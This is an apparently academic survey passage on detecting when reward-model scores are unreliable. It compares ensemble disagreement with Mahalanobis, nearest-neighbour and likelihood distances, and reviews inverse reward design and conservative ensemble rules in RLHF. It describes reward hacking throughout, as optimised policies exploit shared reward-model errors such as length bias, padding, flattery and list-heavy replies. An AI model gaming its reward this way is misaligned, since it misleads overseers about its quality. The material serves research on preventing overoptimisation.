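The Mahalanobis distance is largest for the very long, accurate answer, which is the most unusual. The heads disagree most about the padded answer, because the comparisons never showed whether people were rewarding claims or length. With 10,000 such comparisons, the spread would fall to 0.04 for the very long answer but stay at 1.41 for the padded one. The Mahalanobis distance wouldn't change, since more reference responses only make the estimates of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ more precise.

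The two measures rank responses in the same order when the covariance of the training differences is proportional to that of the reference responses. Miao and colleagues justify their penalty by assuming this proportionality, treating the two responses in each training pair as independent draws from the supervised model. The assumption is doubtful because both responses answer the same prompt. Features such as topic vary widely across the reference set but largely cancel out of the differences. Ordinary variation in topic therefore has little effect on the Mahalanobis distance, but it can have a large effect on $z^\top H^{-1}z$ unless the developer subtracts a reference response to the same prompt.

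Xiaoying Zhang and colleagues proposed adversarial policy optimisation (AdvPO) in 2024. Like the Bayesian linear heads that did best in most of *RewardUQ*'s comparisons, AdvPO avoids training an ensemble. It estimates uncertainty from the hidden states of a single reward model and trains the policy against an unfavourable reward function from the plausible range.

The penalty in such methods comes from a worst-case calculation. Suppose that the plausible weights are all those with $(w-\hat w)^\top H(w-\hat w) \le B$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the lowest score that any of them gives to a response is

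$$\hat w^\top z - \sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}.$$

Miao and colleagues derive their penalty this way, using the covariance of the supervised model's responses in place of $H$ and measuring distances from their mean. Their proof treats the worst case for a whole policy as the average of the worst cases for its responses, but the two differ. If two equally likely responses have hidden states $z$ and $-z$, any change in the weights that lowers one score raises the other by the same amount. The policy's average score then has no uncertainty, yet both responses receive a penalty. Penalizing each response separately is therefore more cautious than the worst case for the policy requires.

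This equivalence between disagreement and distance holds only for heads that share an encoder. Ensemble members with separate encoders can also disagree because they represent the response differently, and that disagreement can't be calculated from one model's hidden states.

### Detecting shifts from the scores alone

Someone who uses a reward model through an outside service may see its scores but not its hidden states. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, adapted a detector for this case from image classification. A classifier computes a score for each class, and its energy is the negative logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of these scores. For a reward model, the two responses in a pair take the place of the classes:

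$$S = -\log\big(e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}\big).$$

High energy is supposed to mean that the input is unfamiliar. LeVine and colleagues tested this with a DeBERTa-based reward model trained on several preference datasets, including one of English summaries. They translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. The false-alarm column gives the share of English pairs that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the translated pairs.

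| Translated part | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5% | – | – |
| Prompt | 70.3% | 10.8% | 0.63 | 72% |
| Response | 65.7% | 20.0% | 0.73 | 71% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% | 0.77 | 60% |

Unfamiliar responses reduced accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts did and were easier to detect. But the detector also flagged 60 to 72% of ordinary inputs, which is far too many for it to work as an alarm.

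LeVine and colleagues also varied the size of the shift by inserting, deleting or replacing words at random. With small changes to the responses, accuracy fell faster than the reward model's confidence, so the model became overconfident. With large changes, confidence fell as well and calibration was excellent. Detection improved as the changes grew, so the detector was weakest on the mildly altered responses where the reward model was most overconfident.

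Energy has a more serious problem during optimisation, because a higher score always makes a response look more familiar. If two responses each score 1, their energy is −1.7, and if each scores 5, it is −5.7. An overrated response found by best-of-n would therefore tend to pass as familiar. Bradley-Terry training also leaves a constant free in the scores for each prompt, and this constant shifts the energy by its full amount. LeVine and colleagues chose energy for convenience and don't claim that it works better than distances between hidden states, which they couldn't assume users would be able to compute.

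### Where hidden-state distances mislead

Distance in hidden-state space can't detect a feature that the encoder has discarded. Suppose the encoder in the two-dimensional example kept only the sum of correct claims and length. The padded answer, with 3 claims in 500 words, would then have the same hidden state as the average reference answer, with 4 claims in 400 words, so its distance would be zero.

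The information bottleneck makes this problem harder to avoid. A feature that never varied in the preference data couldn't improve the predictions, so the bottleneck penalises the encoder for keeping it. Yet some of the most harmful errors involve such features. Repetition and excessive caution presumably varied in the data that trained InfoRM, which may be why they remained visible after compression. A developer can check for a particular blind spot by changing one feature of a response, for example by reversing its conclusion, and measuring how far the hidden state moves compared with ordinary variation.

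The reference set also determines what counts as normal. If the supervised model already refuses many harmless requests, similar refusals will have ordinary distances after reinforcement learning, even if the reward model badly overrates them. A single mean and covariance can also describe a mixed set poorly. Suppose half the reference responses are prose, averaging −3 on one dimension, and half are code, averaging 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The combined set has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3.2. A response at 0 is three standard deviations from both groups, but its distance is zero. Fitting a separate mean for each kind of prompt corrects this.

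A poor reference set matters less when the developer uses the score to compare responses to the same prompt than when they check it against a fixed threshold. Yu and colleagues' predictor still helped best-of-n selection on tasks outside its training data, because an unfamiliar prompt raises the error for all the responses being compared. An alarm with a threshold set on GSM8K might flag nearly every response to a BigBench-Hard problem.

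Finally, a distance increases whether a response is unusually bad or unusually good, so the detector may flag the improvements that reinforcement learning is supposed to produce. This may be a small problem on school maths, where correct answers are common among the supervised model's ordinary responses. It could be a much larger one on a task that the supervised model rarely solves, because a correct solution might then be the outlier. A developer can estimate how often the detector flags improvements by having people compare a sample of flagged responses with the supervised model's answers to the same prompts, then calculating the share of flagged responses they prefer.

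## Choosing between disagreement and distance from the training inputs

A detector that measures distance from the training inputs takes little compute and can catch inputs on which every reward model would make the same mistake. But distance doesn't reflect what people prefer, so a harmless difference raises it as much as a dangerous one. Disagreement responds only to differences that change the reward models' scores, so it can stay low on harmless novelty, but also on harmful novelty to which the models give similar scores.

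### Measures that need no reward model

For text, the simplest measure is the distance to the nearest training examples. The developer uses a general-purpose embedding model to turn each training prompt and response into a vector, embeds the new response the same way, and measures its distance to, for example, the tenth-nearest training vector. Using the tenth instead of the first prevents a single odd training example from making everything near it look familiar.

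Distance to the tenth-nearest neighbour works better than a single mean and covariance when the data fall into groups. In the earlier example of prose averaging −3 and code averaging 3 on one dimension, a response at 0 had a Mahalanobis distance of zero. But its tenth-nearest neighbour would be about 45 times as far away as it would be for a response in the middle of either group, because the data are about 45 times sparser around 0.

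Searching the training data adds little computation. Comparing one vector of 1,000 numbers with 100,000 training vectors takes about 100 million multiplications, while a reward model with 7 billion parameters needs about 7 billion for each token it reads. Yu and colleagues object to an earlier use of embedding distance in best-of-$n$ (Jinnai and colleagues, 2024) because its computation grows with the square of $n$. The computation for searching the training data grows only in proportion to $n$.

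The bigger problem with distance is the embedding used to measure it. A response that calls a drug safe in pregnancy and one that calls it unsafe may differ by two letters, and an embedding that mostly reflects topic could place them almost together.

Another measure for text is the likelihood of a response under the starting policy, usually computed as the average log-probability per token. It doesn't require the reward model's training data, which helps when someone else trained the model. But it measures distance from the starting policy's outputs, and the reward model may have learned from a different model's outputs. Eisenstein and colleagues make the same point about the KL penalty, which averages a related log-ratio over the optimised policy's responses. They add that the policy should move away from its starting point wherever the improvement is reliable.

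Likelihood can also miss rare behaviour. Suppose that one response in 10,000 from the starting policy ends by flattering the user. That rarity lowers the response's log-probability by only $\ln 10{,}000$, or about 9 nats. In a response of 300 tokens, if the log-probability of each token varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 nat, the total has a standard deviation of about 17 nats, so the flattery would be hard to detect. Yet a best-of-n search over 12,500 candidates would have a 71% chance of finding at least one such response. Repetitive text can even have an unusually high likelihood, and so look familiar, because a language model predicts the tenth copy of a sentence with near certainty. A developer who uses likelihood should therefore flag unusually high values as well as unusually low ones.

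An agent's inputs are observations such as positions and speeds. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, bring together several standard measures for this case. Kernel density estimation places a small bump of probability on each of $n$ training observations and averages the bumps:

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{k(x-x_1) + k(x-x_2) + \dots + k(x-x_n)}{n}.$$

Here $k$ is the bump, often a normal density whose width the developer chooses. The novelty score is $-\log \hat p(x)$, with a small constant added to $\hat p(x)$ to keep the logarithm finite. This method works poorly when observations have many dimensions, because even ordinary observations then have few close neighbours. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress and reconstruct the training observations. Its reconstruction error is another novelty score, although a flexible autoencoder may reconstruct unfamiliar observations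 well too. A third score is the error in predicting the next observation from the current one and the agent's action.

### A feature that varied and didn't matter

Suppose the number of commas in a response varied widely in the training comparisons but people didn't care about it, so three linear reward models learned weights of −0.01, 0 and 0.01 for this feature, measured in training standard deviations from its mean. On a response ten standard deviations from the mean, the feature contributes −0.1, 0 and 0.1 to their scores, and the standard deviation of these contributions is only 0.08. Any reasonable distance measure would flag this response, which would be a false alarm if commas really don't matter.

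The members agree because they had plenty of evidence. When a comparison is close to 50-50, it adds $\tfrac14\Delta^2$ to the precision of the weight, where $\Delta$ is the difference in the feature between the two responses. For independent responses $\Delta^2$ averages 2, so $n$ comparisons leave a standard error of about $\sqrt{2/n}$. If the ensemble's spread reflects this uncertainty, as bootstrapping is meant to ensure, then at $t$ standard deviations from the mean

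$$\text{spread} \approx t\sqrt{2/n}.$$

With 20,000 comparisons, the standard error is 0.01, which matches the example. With 200 comparisons, it is 0.1, and the spread at ten standard deviations would be about 1. The distance is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on how much the comparisons showed about the feature.

### Two features that were always equal

In the second case, two features were equal in every training response, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Three members learned weights of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), which all fit the data perfectly. The table shows what happens when the features differ.

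| Input | Members' scores | Spread | Distance, each feature separately | Distance, full covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| (1, −1) | 1, 0, −1 | 0.82 | 1.4 | 14.1 |

Each feature of the second input is within its usual range, so a check on one feature at a time finds nothing wrong. The members disagree for the same reason as on the padded answer in the toy model. A distance that uses the full covariance also flags the input. (Strictly, the covariance matrix has no inverse here. The table adds 0.01 to each diagonal entry, in the way that Mittag and colleagues add a small constant for their Mahalanobis detector.)

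Nearest-neighbour distance is less reliable for this case. With only these two features, the nearest training inputs to (1, −1) lie near (0, 0), about 1.4 away, while (1, 1) has neighbours very close to it. But a text embedding may have 1,000 dimensions. If the other 998 vary independently with variance 1, the squared distance to a typical training input is about 2,000. These two features contribute about 4 of that on average, whether the input is (1, 1) or (1, −1), so the change would barely affect the nearest-neighbour distance. The squared Mahalanobis distance would still rise by 200 from an ordinary value of about 1,000, give or take 45, if the developer has enough reference responses to estimate the covariance.

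### Familiar responses in an unfamiliar comparison

Even a perfect measure of distance between responses can't detect some kinds of novelty. Suppose each training pair consists of two responses from the same language model. Half the pairs come from a model that writes formally and half from one that writes casually, and both models answer every kind of prompt. The training data then contain thousands of responses in each style, so neither style is unusual, but no comparison shows which one people prefer.

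Suppose both responses in every training pair have the same style, coded as 1 for formal and −1 for casual. The style feature then cancels out of every pair, so the ensemble members' weights on it keep their starting values, say −1, 0 and 1. When best-of-n chooses between a formal and a casual candidate, style alone contributes −2, 0 and 2 to the members' margins, a standard deviation of 1.63. This disagreement can reveal that the training pairs never compared formal with casual responses. A distance computed on one response at a time can't reveal this, but a developer could instead compare the difference between the two candidates' vectors with the differences in the training pairs.

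### What disagreement can safely ignore

Disagreement can safely be insensitive to variation only if the data have shown that variation to be irrelevant. The comma example meets this condition if near-zero weights remain correct beyond the training range. But if people start to mind when a response has ten times the usual variation in commas, the true reward falls while all three members still give the feature almost no weight. In that case, the distance alarm would correctly flag the response.

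Features that people care about carry more risk. If the members' weights on helpful detail are 1.99, 2 and 2.01, a response ten standard deviations above average in detail gains about 20 points, again with a spread of 0.08. People may have wanted somewhat more detail than usual, but not that much. Optimisation tends to push responses in this direction because the predicted reward is so high, and the members' disagreement is too low to counteract it.

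Eisenstein and colleagues found that changes of this kind persisted in summaries and dialogue replies even when they used ensembles. They recommend studying uncertainty methods that explicitly represent the shift from the preference data. But measuring each response's distance from that data would have missed some of the changes. The preference data already contained some lists, so any one list in the optimised dialogue replies was fairly ordinary, and only the frequency of lists was new. Detecting that change requires comparing the whole set of optimised replies with the whole set of responses in the preference data.

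A feature that never varied in training doesn't meet the condition either. As in the earlier example with three linear models, members that start with the same weight on the feature don't disagree about it, even when it is very harmful, while members that start with different weights may disagree about a harmless one, such as a new citation format.

### Inverse reward design

The same reasoning applies to a reward function written by hand. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She designs the reward using maps that contain only dirt, grass and the target. When the robot later meets lava, her reward function may still return a number for it, but she never considered whether that number was right.

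Their method treats the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants. It assumes that she is likely to write a reward function if the behaviour it produces on the design map is good by her true standards. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average features of that behaviour, such as the number of grass cells crossed. Given Alice's written weights $\tilde w$, the probability that her true weights are $w$ is

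$$P(w\mid\tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

The constant $\beta$ represents how good Alice is at designing rewards, $P(w)$ is the prior, and $Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward function she could have written. If the design map has no lava, every behaviour on it has a lava count of zero. The lava weight then drops out of both exponentials, and if the prior treats the weights as independent, the lava weight stays as uncertain as it was in the prior. If the map had puddles and the robot went straight through them, that would be some evidence that puddles don't matter, as with the commas.

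Computing $Z(w)$ exactly would require planning a route for every possible reward function, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One uses a finite sample of reward functions. The other sums over possible routes instead, which amounts to treating the written reward as demonstrations of good behaviour on the design map.

Weights sampled from this distribution work like an ensemble. They give similar rewards on familiar terrain and different rewards on lava. For example, three sampled reward functions might all subtract 1 point per step but add −10, 0 and 10 points, respectively, for a lava cell.

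| Route | Scores from the three samples | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps, one through lava | −16, −6, 4 | −6 | −16 |
| 10 steps, no lava | −10, −10, −10 | −10 | −10 |

If the robot plans by the mean of the sampled scores, it goes through the lava, because averaging discards the disagreement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan by the worst sampled score instead, which favours the longer route. A follow-up, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), describes the aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the sampled weights.

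The worst case has to be measured against a reference, since adding a constant to a feature can otherwise change which route looks safest. A reference response solves the same problem for text. In a preliminary comparison, the average features from the design map worked best as the reference. Taking the worst case separately at each step also worked much better than taking it over the whole route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this is because a whole-route minimum needs a single sample that is pessimistic about every kind of terrain.

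The main experiments used grid maps and measured how often the robot entered lava. The design maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. There were four versions:

- In the first, the robot had a feature for lava, but lava was absent from the design map.
- In the second, two sensors always agreed during design. In the test, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. This is the case of the two equal features.
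- In the third, there was no lava feature. Each cell produced 50 numbers, and the written reward came from a linear regression on 1,000 examples of familiar terrain.
- In the fourth, a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward used those labels.

A robot using inverse reward design entered lava much less often than one that took the written reward literally. The method worked about as well with 50 raw numbers as with explicit features. The classifier version was much harder for every method, because the classifier had to put lava into one of the three familiar categories before the reward function scored it.

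This is good evidence that sampling plausible rewards can expose a gap in a specification, but the setting was very simple. The rewards were linear, and the method can't be expected to work unless the prior includes something close to the true reward. The robot also avoids unfamiliar things that Alice would like, such as a giant pot of gold, and a density detector trained on dirt and grass would too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hope to reduce this problem by having the robot ask the designer about uncertain cases.

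### Random noise that looks like novelty

Disagreement has a clear advantage over prediction error when outcomes are random. Researchers who train agents to explore often reward them for reaching novel situations. If the reward is based on prediction error, an agent can get stuck watching a television that shows random images, because the error never goes away.

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, reward the agent for disagreement among five models of its environment instead. Suppose that the next observation is a fixed mean plus noise of variance $v$, and that each model estimates the mean from $m$ past examples. Then

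$$\text{expected squared prediction error} \approx v + \frac{v}{m}, \qquad \text{variance across models} \approx \frac{v}{m}.$$

With $v = 1$ and 10,000 examples, the prediction error is still 1.0001, but the variance across the models has fallen to 0.0001. The models agree because they have learned all they can about the mean.

The first experiment used images of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to another 0, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Disagreement fell almost to zero for both as the models learned, but prediction error stayed higher for the 1s, even though there was nothing more to discover about them.

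In a simulated maze without a television, the two methods did about equally well. When the researchers put a television on the wall and let the agent change channels, disagreement did better. It also did better on Atari games that randomly repeated the agent's previous action half the time. On those games, disagreement among separately trained models did better than disagreement computed with dropout. On ordinary Atari games, which have little randomness, the separately trained models matched or slightly beat the alternatives.

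*URLB* (2021), a benchmark of exploration methods, describes the same advantage and notes that random network distillation can also suffer from the television problem. Yu and colleagues based their novelty score for best-of-n on random network distillation. Their score may be less susceptible to the problem because the hidden state it predicts is a fixed function of the text, but a response full of random content could still look novel every time.

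Likelihood has the same problem with text. A random 20-digit order number adds about 46 nats to the surprise of a response, because the policy can only give each digit a 10% chance. In the 300-token example, that is 2.7 standard deviations, usually enough to set off an alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate. If the training comparisons contained many such numbers and people ignored them, an ensemble would learn to ignore them too.

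These were all models of an environment, and the agents sought novelty instead of avoiding it. The closest equivalent for a reward model is label noise, which, as explained earlier, doesn't necessarily make the members disagree.

### Direct comparisons

On a broader set of faults, disagreement did no better than density. Mittag and colleagues trained one agent to land a simulated spacecraft, fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs, and introduced nine kinds of fault, with 20 runs for each. The faults included noisy sensors, delayed observations, a stuck engine and altered physics. The table gives averages over the nine faults for six of the detectors. The last column shows the share of normal moments that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of faulty moments.

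| Detector | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error of an ensemble | 0.874 | 38% |
| Statistics of recent observations | 0.839 | 38% |
| Density | 0.730 | 61% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 67% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% |

With only one agent and 20 runs per fault, the gap between density and disagreement is too small to be meaningful. Disagreement was not the best detector for any of the nine faults. Density was best for a stuck engine (0.919) and for an abrupt shift in all the observations (0.997). The ensemble's prediction error was best for the three faults in the physics and for delayed observations.

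Prediction error beat disagreement on altered physics because it uses the actual outcome. Disagreement depends only on what the models predict from the current observation and action. If the observation and action look normal, the models agree on what should happen next, and the score doesn't change when something else happens. Prediction error is the best detector in this table, but it can't be used to check a reward model's score for an unlabelled response, because the actual outcome would be the true reward, which is unknown.

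Two practical lessons carry over. The first is that scores can rise for reasons unrelated to faults. Even on normal runs, several detectors' scores drifted upwards over time, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68 for telling late moments from early ones, so Mittag and colleagues compared faulty and normal runs at the same time steps. With text, length could mislead in a similar way, so a fair test should compare optimised and ordinary responses of similar length. The second lesson is that the choice of threshold can delay an alarm. The prediction-error detector ranked best, but its alarm took an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334 because its threshold was the highest score from any held-out normal moment.

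For language models, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing disagreement with distance on reward models, in *Pessimism's Paradox*. They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter policy on preference data, with weak, medium and strong penalties for leaving the starting policy, and optimised each version against an ensemble of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models. With a stronger penalty, the responses' hidden states were closer to the average of the reward model's training data, but the members' average disagreement was higher: 1.80 with the weak penalty, 2.03 with the medium and 2.09 with the strong.

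This would be a striking case of disagreement detecting what distance missed, but the evidence is weak. Three policies would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. The paper's diagram of the mechanism shows the responses far from the training data, which contradicts the measured distance. That distance came from one member's hidden states, not from the input text. The members' raw scores also include the arbitrary constant for each prompt. The paper did not compare how well distance and disagreement predict errors on individual responses.

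*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses the standard deviation across reward models to detect unfamiliar responses and cites successes with ensemble disagreement in continuous control, computer vision and language processing. Those successes don't show that distance from the training inputs would have done worse. There seems to be no published test of whether ensemble disagreement or an input distance, such as nearest-neighbour distance in a general text embedding, better predicts errors in the reward on the same responses. The case for either measure on reward models therefore rests mostly on the linear examples and on evidence from agents.

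### When to run both

The next table shows which measure, disagreement or distance, should raise an alarm in each case. Except where stated, it assumes that the ensemble members' predictions differ wherever the training data don't constrain them.

| Case | Disagreement | Input distance | Is the score wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant feature at an extreme value | No | Yes | Only if the feature matters at that extreme |
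| Rewarded feature far beyond its training range | Often no | Yes | Quite possibly |
| Features that were always equal come apart | Yes | Yes with full covariance, perhaps not with nearest neighbours | Possibly |
| Two familiar styles compared for the first time | Yes | No | Possibly |
| New feature, members start alike | No | Yes, if the embedding represents it | Unknown |
| New feature, members start differently | Yes | Yes, if the embedding represents it | Unknown |
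| Familiar response that annotators consistently overrated | No | No | Yes |

A developer with only one reward model has to use a distance, either in the inputs or in the hidden states. Someone with an ensemble but no access to its training data can use disagreement and perhaps likelihood. If the ensemble and the data are both available, it makes sense to try both disagreement and an input distance before any strong optimisation, because the distance adds little computation. In the world-model experiments described earlier, combining disagreement with a score for data coverage ranked errors better than disagreement alone.

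Two alarms also produce more false alarms than one. Setting each threshold at a false-alarm rate of 0.5% keeps the total at or below 1%, but each alarm then catches less than it would at 1%. Suppose that disagreement catches 35 of 100 overrated responses at a 1% rate. At 0.5% it catches 30, and distance catches 25. If both catch 10 of the same responses, the pair catches 45, clearly more than disagreement alone at 1%. If they share 22, the pair catches only 33, and the developer would do better with disagreement alone. A few hundred labelled responses from the optimised policy should be enough for a rough estimate of the overlap.

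Knowing which measure is high also helps in choosing what to label next. When only distance is high, people should judge responses with more extreme values of the unusual feature to see whether the trend the ensemble members learned continues. When only disagreement is high, the most useful comparisons are between familiar responses that were never compared in the old data. When both are low, people still need to check responses at random occasionally, because consistent labeling mistakes affect neither measure.

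## Acting on disagreement when optimising a policy

A developer who finds high disagreement on a response can lower its reward, drop it from training or ask someone to label it. These measures work best against mistakes that only some of the reward models make. They do nothing about responses that every model overrates, which optimisation tends to find.

### Turning several scores into one reward

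Coste and colleagues compare three ways to combine the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ of an ensemble's members:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac1k\sum_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_i (r_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2.$$

The mean ignores disagreement. The worst-case rule takes the lowest member's score, and the variance-penalised rule subtracts a multiple of the variance.

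The worst-case rule uses the lowest score in the ensemble, which exceeds the true reward only if every member overrates the response. If the members' errors are normally distributed and average zero, five members all overrate a response 3% of the time when the errors are independent, 17% of the time at a correlation of 0.5 and 35% at 0.9. The rule has no coefficient to tune, but its penalty grows with the size of the ensemble. With normally distributed scores, the lowest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of five 1.16 and the lowest of twenty 1.87.

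Eisenstein and colleagues also tried subtracting the standard deviation instead of the variance. The choice matters more than it may seem. Suppose that moving a policy a distance $t$ in some direction raises the mean score by $t$ and the spread by $st$. The two penalised rewards are then

$$t - \lambda s^2t^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad t(1-\lambda s).$$

With a variance penalty, the reward peaks at $t = 1/(2\lambda s^2)$, which is 4 for $s = \lambda = 0.5$, so the policy stops moving there. With a standard deviation penalty, the reward keeps rising with $t$ if $\lambda s$ is below 1 and falls from the start if it is above 1. The variance penalty also requires retuning $\lambda$ whenever the scale of the scores changes, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

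Bradley-Terry training lets each reward model add an arbitrary constant to all its scores for a given prompt. These constants don't affect how the ensemble's mean ranks responses to that prompt, but they can undermine the worst-case rule, which uses the lowest score from any member. If one member's constant for a prompt is 10 points below the others', that member will give the lowest score to nearly every response, and the developer will in effect be optimising a single reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues call the minimum meaningless unless training removes these differences. Subtracting each member's score for a reference response from its other scores for the same prompt also removes them.

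Developers can discard uncertain responses instead of penalising them. Lou and colleagues found that training only on the reward predictions with lower uncertainty produced better policies than training on all of them. But a discarded response gives the policy no feedback, so reinforcement learning doesn't directly make that response less likely. A penalty does if it lowers the reward below that of the alternatives. In best-of-n, developers need a fallback for prompts where they discard every candidate.

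Of these responses, labelling takes the most time, but it's the only one that can correct the reward model. However, the active learning experiments showed that the comparisons with the most disagreement aren't reliably the most useful to label.

### When to reward disagreement

While people are still supplying labels, it can make sense to add disagreement to the reward. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, did this for simulated robots. Their method, RUNE, trains the agent on

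$$R_{\text{mean}} + \beta_t \times \text{standard deviation}, \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0(1-\rho)^t,$$

so the bonus shrinks as training step $t$ increases. The ensemble had three reward functions with different random starting weights, each limited to outputs between −1 and 1. They learned from the same comparisons in different random batches. A script with access to the true reward acted as the teacher and made no mistakes.

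RUNE raised the final success rate on most of the robot-arm tasks. With 10,000 comparisons, success at sweeping an object into a hole rose from 80% to 100%. With 5,000, success at unlocking a door rose from 66% to 80%, but the standard deviation across the five runs was about 40 points, so that gain could easily be chance. Liang and colleagues also report that RUNE learned faster than methods with bonuses for unfamiliar states or for errors in predicting the next state. A bonus for reward disagreement should direct the agent towards behaviour whose reward is still uncertain given the teacher's answers, whereas a bonus for unfamiliar states can draw a robot to many states that have nothing to do with the task.

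A bonus for disagreement is right when trying new behaviour does no harm and someone will label it before it matters. The agent tries behaviour with an uncertain score, the teacher compares it with other behaviour, and the retrained reward functions agree more. If nobody will update the reward model, a bonus only makes the policy seek out unreliable scores, so the developer should subtract disagreement instead. The developer should also subtract it when responses go straight to users. One project may need a bonus while collecting comparisons and a penalty while training the final policy. RUNE's bonus fades towards zero but never becomes a penalty.

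### The case for conservative rewards

Coste and colleagues were the first to study whether ensembles reduce overoptimisation in language models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences supplied the true reward. This larger model also scored pairs of the policy's responses to label training data for reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers made two versions of the labels, one clean and one with 25% flipped to imitate disagreement among annotators. Each ensemble had five members, which reached 60 to 75% accuracy on held-out comparisons.

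For best-of-n, the researchers drew up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 GPU-hours to generate and score. With the 44-million-parameter reward models, all three ensemble rules improved the final true reward over the average single model, by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. These percentages depend on where the reward scale puts zero, so they are hard to compare with those from other studies. With noisy labels, the mean rule still led to overoptimisation, but the worst-case and variance-penalised rules did not.

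Much of that improvement therefore required several reward models but no penalty on their disagreement. The penalty itself prevented the later decline under noisy labels.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. In PPO without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of true reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less. With noisy labels, the mean rule did best at a coefficient of 0.1. The conservative rules also helped with the 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, which were almost as large as the policy.

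The settings mattered surprisingly little. Going from three members to four made a noticeable difference, but a fifth usually added little. Most reasonable values of $\lambda$ worked.

Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance among the 44-million-parameter members during PPO.

| Labels | Rule | Variance at the start | Change during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Mean | Low | Almost tripled |
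| Clean | Variance-penalised | Low | Rose slightly |
| 25% flipped | Mean | Much higher | Rose to about 2.5 times its starting value |
| 25% flipped | Variance-penalised, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Much higher | Rose by about 20% |

They don't report the variance under the worst-case rule. The growth under the mean rule suggests that the policy was exploiting individual members that gave unusually high scores. The small growth under the penalty is weaker evidence, because the policy was trained to keep the variance low. It could have done so by avoiding overrated responses or by finding ones that all five members overrated. But the true reward shows that the penalty mostly helped in this experiment.

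### Why Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic

Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced overoptimisation, but that several kinds of reward hacking remained even when the members were pretrained separately. Their experiments differed from those of Coste and colleagues in ways that made shared errors more likely or easier to see.

The biggest difference is probably the labels. Coste and colleagues took theirs from the same model that supplied the true reward, so if that model gave long answers higher scores, long answers really were better by the experiment's standard. The only errors in the labels were random flips, which don't consistently favour any kind of response. Human judgements can contain consistent biases, and all the ensemble members will learn them. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference labels for Reddit summaries and dialogue, and optimisation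 amplified the annotators' slight preference for longer summaries.

While Coste and colleagues followed the reward and KL divergence over a fixed number of training steps, Eisenstein and colleagues also trained each policy roughly to convergence at several strengths of KL penalty. They point out that a policy partway through training may not have reached the highest reward possible at its current KL divergence. A run that stops early can therefore look safe because the policy hasn't yet found the reward model's errors.

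The choice of ensemble doesn't easily explain why the two studies differ. Coste and colleagues used only finetune ensembles, while Eisenstein and colleagues also tested pretrain ensembles, which did better. Testing the better kind should have made ensembles look more useful, but it also showed that some reward hacks persist even when the ensemble is more varied. Coste and colleagues didn't track specific changes in the policy's style.

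The two studies also differ on which rule is best. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences, with the mean usually best or close to it and the minimum worse overall. The conservative rules did slightly better on Reddit summaries with smaller reward models. This fits the idea that penalties help most when ensemble members make many separate mistakes, as small models trained on noisy labels probably do. It would also explain why the mean did badly in Coste and colleagues' noisy experiments.

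Both results can be right, because a conservative rule can stop overoptimisation when random label noise and small differences in training cause most of it, but fail when errors in the labels bias all the ensemble members in the same way. Long training runs that use human labels will probably give results closer to those of Eisenstein and colleagues.

### How optimisation finds shared errors

Suppose that best-of-n has to choose between two responses and that the variance penalty uses $\lambda = 0.5$.

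| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Members' scores | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 2, 3, 4, 1, 5 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Lowest score | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Variance | 0.004 | 2.0 |
| Variance-penalised reward | 2.998 | 2.0 |
| True reward | −1 | 2.5 |

The mean score doesn't distinguish between the responses. Both conservative rules select A, which is 3.5 points worse. A filter would discard B and keep A. A developer who asks for a label where disagreement is highest would learn that B is worth 2.5, close to its mean score, but nothing about A.

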